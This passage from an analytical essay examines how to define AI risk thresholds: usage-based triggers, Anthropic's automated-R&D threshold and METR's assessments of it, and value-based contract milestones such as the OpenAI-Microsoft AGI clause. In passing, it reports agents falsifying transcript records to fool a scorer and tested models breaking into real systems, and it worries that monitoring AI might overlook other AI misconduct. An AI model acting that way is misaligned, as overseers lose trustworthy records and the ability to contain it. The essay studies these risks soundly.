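But this reply holds only where there are defences to overcome. A system needs hacking skill to break into a place that people have tried to keep it out of. A system whose owner has given it control of a chemical plant can cause a disaster with one wrong command, and poor judgement makes that more likely. At most companies, the worst system B could do is ruin its owner, which is serious but far less so than the catastrophes in Anthropic's policy. At a few companies it could do far more harm, and a skill threshold would treat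 them all alike.

### Does usage change too often?

A more practical objection to usage thresholds is that permissions and habits change every day, while safeguards take months to build. A developer can test a model once and prepare for what it finds, but cannot reassess the model every time someone connects it to another database. A company could also withdraw an agent's access shortly before an audit and restore it afterwards.

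Regular reports only partly solve this problem. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and an agent could gain and lose access to many systems between reports. A clause could instead take effect when someone tries to grant a particular permission, such as the right to change training code or move money without approval. Organisations can require a review before granting it, as they do for new employees. The trigger would then be a single recorded decision, and nobody would have to keep measuring how the system is used.

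A harder problem is that people can be wrong about what access a system has. In these incidents, OpenAI thought its agents were isolated, and the tests in which Claude models broke into real systems were supposed to be offline. A clause based on the permissions staff had approved would not have covered either incident. Someone has to check what the system can actually reach, for example by trying to connect to outside systems from within the test environment.

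Logs are not completely reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and his colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but an auditor who relied on those transcripts would still have been misled. Records that the agents cannot edit would be better evidence.

Usage thresholds are most practical for systems that a developer runs internally, where it controls the permissions and can inspect the environment. When customers run the agents, the developer often does not know what the agents can access, so the customer would have to be responsible for reviewing new permissions.

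## How should a threshold for automated AI research be defined?

AI developers rely on their own systems most in AI research, where the systems write code, run experiments and help train their successors. Developers use automated R&D thresholds to detect a sharp speed-up in this work, which could outpace testing and safeguards and make it hard for staff to follow what their systems are doing. A drafter can define the threshold by whether AI could replace the researchers, how much it helps them, or how fast AI itself is improving.

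### Three definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a replacement test and a faster-progress test, and meeting either one crosses the threshold. OpenAI and Google combine the definitions differently. The OpenAI column gives the High and Critical levels for self-improvement from OpenAI's 2025 framework.

| Definition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
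| Replacement | Models could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent | A model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Assistance | None | High: as much help as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
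| Faster progress | Capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Critical: a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate (in the September 2025 version) |

Anthropic's and Google's replacement tests combine autonomy with cost. They concern what a model can do, so system C, the expert fleet, could meet them even if people continued to approve all its work.

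The cost limit excludes models that could do the work but are too expensive to make a difference. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year and the AI substitute costs $50 million, the company would do better to hire 100 more researchers with the same money. In this example, Anthropic's factor of five sets the limit at $2.5 million, while Google's would be close to $500,000. Anthropic's looser limit gives some warning, since AI gets cheaper. If running costs fell threefold each year, a model at that limit would cost the same as a researcher about 18 months later.

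An assistance test is a skill trigger that measures how much more researchers get done with AI. It can be met early, while people still make every decision, but more activity can easily be mistaken for more progress. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Some of that code may be routine work that nobody would have bothered with before.

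A test based on faster progress applies however people and machines divide the work, so it tracks the feared harm most closely of the three, at least where that harm comes from speed. But the drafter has to rule out other causes of faster progress, such as a large purchase of chips, and the evidence takes time to build up.

### What does it mean to double the rate of progress?

Anthropic measures progress here as "effective scaleup", which combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithms. Switching to an algorithm that gets the same result with a third of the compute counts the same as tripling the compute.

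In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× in a year, so the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9×. Anthropic defines double the rate as two years of baseline progress in one year, which compounds to 9 × 9 = 81×. On the same scale, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would be 9^5, or about 59,000× in a year.

If compute still grows only 3×, algorithms have to supply the other 27×, which is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons similarly and then asks how much faster the researchers would have to work. Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as time to think of them. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour. The company would need nine times the labour to make algorithmic progress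 three times as fast without more computing power for experiments.

Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. She raises her estimate to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and says it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is consistent with her estimate, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

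In the same model, doubling research labour would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.41. The yearly scale-up would rise from 9× to about 14×, which is only 1.2 times the baseline rate on a log scale. A clause triggered by a doubling of researchers' productivity would therefore take effect much earlier than one triggered by a doubling of the rate of progress.

### From an entry-level researcher to the whole staff

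Under Anthropic's March 2025 policy, a model reached the lower research level if it could replace an entry-level researcher, which was a low bar. In February 2026, two weeks after reporting that it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached this level, the company replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The version now in force has no entry-level test, and its threshold is met only if the models can replace every research scientist and engineer.

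Dropping the old test is defensible. It is hard to apply because companies rarely give junior researchers a fixed list of duties, and replacing junior staff is some way from the danger itself. Even so, the company gave up an early warning just as it was becoming difficult to say that the test had not been met.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described the faster-progress test as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress and said that this did not significantly change the policy. That is fair if Anthropic had always meant progress, but for readers who had assumed it meant researcher productivity, the threshold became much higher.

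Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the automated R&D threshold among the parts of the policy that had changed since the previous such report. As version 3.4 now has it, the faster-progress test has four conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI.
2. The new rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
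3. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The two baselines rule out different cases. If a company bought enough chips to grow its compute 27× in a year instead of 3×, its effective scale-up would be 81× with no help from AI. Progress would be twice as fast as before but no faster than expected, so the first condition would fail.

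The second condition excludes cases where AI only keeps progress steady. Suppose the easy discoveries run out and the yearly scale-up would fall from 9× to 3× without AI, but AI keeps it at 9×. Since 9× is two successive 3× scale-ups, AI has doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been. The threshold is still not met, because the rate is no higher than before. It would not be met even if progress would have stopped altogether without AI.

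Whether that is right depends on the harm in question. Someone who fears that capabilities will advance faster than safeguards can argue that if progress keeps its usual pace, there is as much time to prepare as before. This reasoning doesn't apply to sabotage or loss of understanding, because a company that could not make progress without its AI systems would depend on them completely, however slowly capability scores rose. Anthropic would have to address that case through its threshold for misaligned systems, which covers heavy reliance.

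The second baseline also gives the developer some room for judgement. The 2018–2024 average was fixed, but Anthropic now has to choose the fastest earlier period and decide whether AI was already making a "significant" contribution during it. If progress in that period ran at 1.5 times the old average, the threshold is three times the old average.

### METR's criticism in May

Anthropic's February risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR agreed with this conclusion but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. METR was persuaded partly by its own tests and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated a whole field.

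Its most important objection for a drafter was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of a researcher's work almost instantly, while the researcher does the rest at the usual speed. Each project then takes about a tenth of the time, but the AI still cannot replace anyone, so a company that looked only for replacement would see no cause for concern.

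METR also criticized a survey of staff about how they used the model, saying that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR recommended a bigger survey and other evidence that would reveal acceleration earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report relied substantially on non-public material, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

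### The November assessment

METR then investigated for itself, placing the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

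METR's access was unusually broad but had limits. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

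The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
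| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

Recent internal models raised Anthropic's main estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×. Mowshowitz writes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. An outsider with only the public scores would have had a weaker case that the threshold was near.

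The 1.4× figure is not easy to dismiss, despite the enthusiasm about the 2× figure. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth since. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the wider comparison misleading. Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of "AI progress" without specifying whose. The threshold is clearly not met at 1.4×, but at 1.9× the answer depends on rounding, so a dispute about which models to include could decide the outcome.

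METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. This would still satisfy the third condition, because AI only has to account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but it thinks factors other than AI probably had a larger role in late 2025.

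Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because it is redacted. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a real concern when the subject is speeding up AI research. But according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, the redactions cover the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Mowshowitz says they also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Those reasons and that analysis are the main evidence for the third and fourth conditions, so the public can examine the speed but has to rely on METR's judgment about its cause.

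### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold in July?

In the public version of its August risk report, which covered its models up to 15 July, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in its research from AI but put it below twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

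METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a yearly scale-up of about 76×, compared with 81× at the threshold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

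By November some observers were less hesitant. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic announced the change in documents for its stock market flotation. In its first filing, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

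The second amendment, on 10 November, declared the threshold met. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The amendment also removed a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic by contrast did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and said that it did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the system card is about a model and the other document is about where the company's research is heading.

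A threshold for automated AI research can be defined by whether a company's progress has doubled, but this is an odd capability threshold because nobody can check it by testing one model before release. The pace of progress depends on how many copies of the model the company runs, what its staff use them for and how much computing power they have for experiments. Another developer could have the same model and not meet the threshold. In this respect, the faster-progress test resembles a usage threshold more than a test of skill.

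The case for acting on expectations is strong. A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the company has finished the models behind it, and researchers need several models to tell a trend from a lucky release. If Anthropic had to wait for a full year of doubled progress, it would make two years' worth of advances before the safeguards were due. OpenAI's framework reflects the same problem, since it calls its research-agent test a leading indicator and its speed test a lagging one.

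Expectations are also much harder to check. METR's assessment lists forecasts for future models among the redacted material, and the filing does not identify the models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date. Forecasts in this field have also been poor. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold could make a low forecast, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. Anthropic's forecast was inconvenient for the company, which makes its declaration more credible, but a clause should not depend on developers making inconvenient forecasts.

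### What the declaration changed

It did not stop any training or withdraw any model. Under the policy, Anthropic's own plans at this threshold are to:

- pursue ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
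- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings and by testing whether its auditing methods can be fooled
- get better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them
- report on this work, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic had started or finished some of this beforehand. It launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the bug-hunting goal on 6 October, almost three months before the target date and five weeks before the declaration. For that goal, an automated system competed against bounty hunters who were trying to get past the filters for biological weapons. A milestone clause should encourage early preparation, but this also means that the declaration required less new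 work than the list suggests.

The logging plan addresses a danger that the speed figures do not measure. In the filing, Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of its research, to the point where no group of people could easily understand or control those processes. If AI systems also search the logs, the company has to consider whether one system would overlook another's misconduct.

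The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue that even state-backed thieves could not make much use of its models, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. It describes even the goals in its roadmap as public targets rather than "hard commitments". OpenAI's policy is stricter as written, because it requires the company to halt development at its Critical level.

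Two days after the declaration, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. A week later, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, summarised a Financial Times report on the declaration, along with criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that accuses Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself. For that group, logging and reports are not a sufficient response when the threshold is crossed.

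### Which definition fired first?

The test for faster progress was the first in Anthropic's current policy to be triggered, and only because the company is allowed to act on what it expects. If only observed progress counted, whether the test had been met would still be in dispute, because the main estimate is 1.9× and its interval includes values above and below 2×.

An assistance test would almost certainly have been met earlier. OpenAI's High level is roughly equivalent to giving each researcher the help of one good engineer. If that doubles research labour, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast in the simple model above. Anthropic's figures for code and its staff's reports of a 12-fold speed-up both suggest help well above that level, even allowing generously for exaggeration. The old entry-level test might have been met too, since Anthropic could barely rule it out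 in February.

A threshold of full replacement, with AI leading 100% of the work, would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The exact share is doubtful because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but people were still leading most of the work when the company's progress had roughly doubled. OpenAI's fivefold speed test would also have missed this acceleration, although OpenAI's High level offers an earlier warning.

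Even with the faster-progress test, the declaration may have come late. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took another 118 days to declare it. At double speed, that is nearly eight months of progress at the old rate. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which each acceleration feeds the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. Such an extrapolation is not a reliable forecast, but if it held, a four-month delay would be a third of that time.

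Anthropic notes in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements. An assistance test would suit that purpose. It depends on surveys and estimates of the kind METR criticised, so it is too vague to justify halting a company's research, but a false alarm that led to closer measurement would do little harm. Faster progress is the better trigger for expensive safeguards, provided someone outside the company can see the forecasts. Replacement is still worth testing for, because a company that no longer needs its researchers has also lost the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

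## Does economic value make a good trigger in contracts?

The best-known value trigger was in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. For years, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had created artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. No agreed test for AGI exists, so the companies needed their own way to decide whether OpenAI had reached it. They changed it more than once before dropping the milestone in April 2026.

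### From a charter to a contract

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines autonomy, skill and economic value, and a system has to satisfy all three. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the idea from the charter into OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

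The charter's definition is fine for a mission statement, but a contract would need to be more specific. "Most" work could mean most occupations or most wages. If AI outperforms people in nine occupations that each account for 5% of wages, but not in a tenth that accounts for the other 55%, it meets the definition by occupation count but not by wages. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, or whether "highly autonomous" describes what a system can do or what people let it do.

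Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse. This suited OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, since a commercial partner would not automatically get it.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* places that power with its board. OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding, or just from threatening one during negotiations, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late finding or none. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by October 2025 and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon.

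### The $100 billion test

A 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly added a financial test. Willison quotes a December 2024 account of documents OpenAI gave investors. According to that account, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to.

The $100 billion figure came from what OpenAI had promised its investors and had nothing to do with AI. If OpenAI had promised them a tenth as much, the same contract would have set the threshold for AGI at $10 billion. The threshold is quite sensible as a commercial term, because it let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early backers in full. It also meant that OpenAI could not end those rights just by giving an impressive demonstration.

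The reported test was the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits, so applying it would have required a forecast. Suppose a new system makes $5 billion in profit in its first year. Its total profits would reach $100 billion after 20 years if annual profits stayed flat, but during the fifth year if they doubled every year. Two honest accountants could therefore disagree by 15 years about when the system would reach the total. The decision still belonged to OpenAI, which gained from the optimistic forecast.

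A Reuters commentary, *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, argued that a contractual dispute was almost inevitable because the agreement was so opaque and so much money was at stake, but the companies renegotiated instead.

### An expert panel, then a calendar

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced terms under which most of the same rights no longer depended on AGI.

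| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

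Under the October terms, OpenAI still gained from an early finding, which would have ended its payments and Microsoft's exclusivity. Microsoft still gained from a later finding, but an early one would have hurt it less than before because it would have kept its licence for models and products.

The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, but less against a late one, because under the announced terms its job began only when OpenAI declared AGI. This limitation hardly mattered while OpenAI wanted to declare early, but it would have mattered if OpenAI had come to prefer not to declare AGI, for example because a declaration would attract regulators.

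The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what definition it would use. In February 2026 they said the contractual definition was unchanged, without saying what it was. Public summaries of OpenAI's definition also vary. Fortune's version covers AI that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. It leaves out autonomy and physical work and does not require AI to outperform humans, so a system could easily meet it without meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter.

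The April terms made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. Nobody has to decide whether AGI exists to work out what OpenAI owes, and neither company gains from the answer. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the ones it resells.

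The new deal still has a value trigger, however. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until the payments reach an undisclosed cap, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If the cap were $40 billion, the payments would stop after $200 billion of qualifying revenue. An auditor can check whether that point has been reached without judging how intelligent OpenAI's systems are.

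The October agreement had other milestones too. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they met "requisite capability criteria". The announcement gave no figures for the thresholds or the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how strict they were.

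### Did Amazon's investment depend on AGI?

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at the start and $35 billion later. The Information's *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* reported that the money could depend on an IPO or on AGI. The published contract confirms one of these two conditions.

Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter that governs the $35 billion, sets out two events that would require Amazon to pay. One is a public listing. The other is a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon would have five business days from OpenAI's notice to buy all the remaining shares. If neither happened by the end of 2028, Amazon's obligation would lapse. The companies redacted the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event, as well as the "Specified Events" that could hold up the investment.

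OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that AGI was not the hidden milestone. The remark rules out another clause like Microsoft's, but it is consistent with a deal in which a large payment *starts* at AGI.

The question soon stopped mattering in practice, because the letter also let Amazon buy the shares at any time. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public. Wehner's (2026) *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June for a possible flotation, but under the letter Amazon's deadline could not arrive until after a public filing.

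Amazon did not explain why it paid. The second-quarter purchase was probably voluntary, since a Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy everything at once. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese summary by 张 of a Financial Times report, describes the two triggers as a stock market listing and a major AI breakthrough, and reports that neither had occurred. Amazon agreed to pay in full after OpenAI's April deal with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to use other cloud providers.

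An AGI-like trigger is plausible and well reported, but the public contract does not establish that it existed, and no one ever had to apply it. Amazon could ignore its own milestone because the milestone existed for the companies' benefit, as is normal in business. A safety trigger mostly protects outsiders, who lose that protection if the developer waives it.

### What contract law wants from a milestone

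American lawyers would call a milestone like this a condition. The Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law that Open Casebook's *Breach* reproduces, defines a condition as "an event, not certain to occur", that must happen before someone has to perform their side of the contract. In general, the event has to be clear enough for a judge to tell whether it has happened. A judge could tell much more easily whether a regulator had cleared a device than whether a company had achieved AGI.

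Even triggers based on clear events can cause expensive disputes. In April 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion. J&J promised up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's products reached ten milestones. Buyers and sellers use such payments, called earnouts, when they can't agree on what an unfinished product is worth. *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, explains the dispute that followed.

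The contract tied the milestones for one robot, iPlatform, to one fast route through US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, open to devices that resemble one already on the market. After the sale, the FDA decided that iPlatform would have to take a slower route first. J&J treated this as the end of its duty to pursue the milestones. It had also made iPlatform compete with J&J's own surgical robot, which drew resources away, and it changed staff incentives to no longer reward reaching the milestones. Later it stopped developing iPlatform.

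None of the ten milestones was reached. Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders, and in 2024 a Delaware court awarded them more than $1 billion. J&J appealed, and in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) the Delaware Supreme Court upheld part of the ruling and reversed part.

J&J won on the first iPlatform milestone. The trial judge had ruled that J&J should have used the slower route, because this would have preserved the bargain at little extra cost. The Supreme Court disagreed because the contract named the fast route, the parties could have foreseen that the FDA might change its mind, and courts fill gaps only for developments that nobody could have anticipated. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein's *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* attributes about $300 million of the original award to this milestone.

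J&J lost on the later iPlatform milestones. These were still possible because the robot, once cleared by the FDA through any route, could have served as its own precedent for the fast route. J&J had promised to put the same effort into them as it usually put into its "priority" devices. The contract let it weigh ten factors, including profitability, but the court held that this discretion allowed J&J to choose between reasonable paths, not to take steps that would predictably prevent the milestones from being met. The court also upheld a finding of fraud, because J&J's chief executive had called a separate $100 million milestone "highly certain" without disclosing that a patient had died in a study on which it depended.

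The case ended on 26 January 2026 with a judgment of about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders. That was almost seven years after the sale, even though the milestones were fairly precise and a government agency decided whether each had been met.

The J&J case bears directly on AI contracts because Delaware law governs the letter agreement between OpenAI and Amazon, and disputes under that agreement go first to the court that tried the case. Suppose a contract promises $1 billion when a model scores 90% on a named benchmark, and the benchmark's owner withdraws it because the answers have leaked. Benchmarks often leak or saturate, and the parties could have planned for that, so a Delaware judge would probably not substitute another test unless the contract provided for one.

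The other lesson is that whoever owes the money often decides how hard to try to meet the trigger, as J&J did. Under the reported $100 billion test, OpenAI could have influenced its profits through its prices and its spending on research. The J&J contract addressed this problem by forbidding the company to act with the intention of avoiding a payment, and it set the company's usual practice as the standard for its efforts. An AI contract could similarly require a developer to test and sell the model as it does its other leading models.

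These tools are weaker for a safety trigger. The trial court valued the missed milestones at their expected payout when the parties signed. For example, a $100 million payment with a 60% chance of coming due would be valued at $60 million. No comparable sum would repair the harm from an epidemic, and the victims would usually not be parties to the contract.

### Is profit a measure of danger?

Profit depends on how many people buy a product, what they pay and what it costs to supply. Suppose a developer sells 10 billion AI tasks a year at $1 each, and each costs 40 cents to run. It makes $6 billion before other expenses. If a rival forces the price down to 45 cents and sales stay the same, it makes $500 million, a twelfth as much. The developer is now further from a profit milestone, even though the model's abilities and any danger from it are unchanged.

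Price cuts like this are routine. OpenAI cut the prices of two of its models on 30 July 2026, according to PYMNTS. Adoption is also hard to predict. ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users that month, seven months later than OpenAI had first projected. A developer that gives away a model's weights might never earn anything from the model, however capable it is.

A profit trigger would also have come too late for Astra, which had no customers when OpenAI first warned about its hacking skills. The main model behind the attack on Hugging Face would never have met the trigger, because OpenAI never intended to sell that model.

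An economic trigger can also give false alarms, since a company could make $100 billion from a pleasant but mediocre assistant that a few billion people use to write emails. And it could miss all three of the invented systems. System A (the expert adviser) could help a poisoner while earning very little, and System B (the middling agent with administrator access) could ruin its owner without ever making a profit for its developer. System C (the fleet of expert researchers) might produce no sales because its developer keeps it for internal use.

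Economic value still has advantages as a trigger. Auditors already check companies' accounts, and it is difficult to fake billions of dollars of revenue for long. Revenue is a better measure than profit, because a developer can shrink its profit by spending more on research or moving costs between subsidiaries. Customers' spending also reflects whether a system is useful for real work, which benchmarks often get wrong. These advantages help in measuring a business, but they do little to connect the measurement to a harm.

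### Benchmarks of paid work

One way to avoid the delay is to test whether AI *could* do paid work before anyone sells it. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as legal briefs and engineering drawings. Other experts compare the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which is which.

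At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, gave a very different result. It contains 240 complete freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and game development. Each took a person about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

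These scores are about a year old, and current models would probably do much better on both, but the gap between them is still instructive. GDPval gives the model a well-described task, usually with the files it needs, and asks for one document or similar product. A freelance project may involve many files in unusual formats, and one broken file can make the whole delivery worthless. A clause that took effect when AI could do "half of paid work" might, in the same autumn, have been close to taking effect on one benchmark and far from it on the other.

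Both benchmarks are skill tests with questions chosen on economic grounds, and neither number is a share of the economy. An employer couldn't necessarily hand over 71% of the work to a model that wins or ties 71% of comparisons, because the employer may not know which results are bad. Both benchmarks also leave out physical work and the many parts of a job that nobody would write down as a task.

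A trigger based on the value of work can also stop being met when prices fall. Imagine an economy that pays $100 in wages, $60 of it for tasks that AI can now do. AI can then do 60% of the work by value. Suppose competition from AI cuts the price of those tasks by 90%, to $6, while the other $40 stays the same. The tasks AI can do now make up $6 out of $46, or 13%. A 50% trigger that was met before would no longer be met, even though AI can still do all the same tasks. A drafter can avoid this by valuing tasks at the wages of a fixed year, much as OpenAI compares biological uplift with the tools of 2021.

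### A definition based on skill

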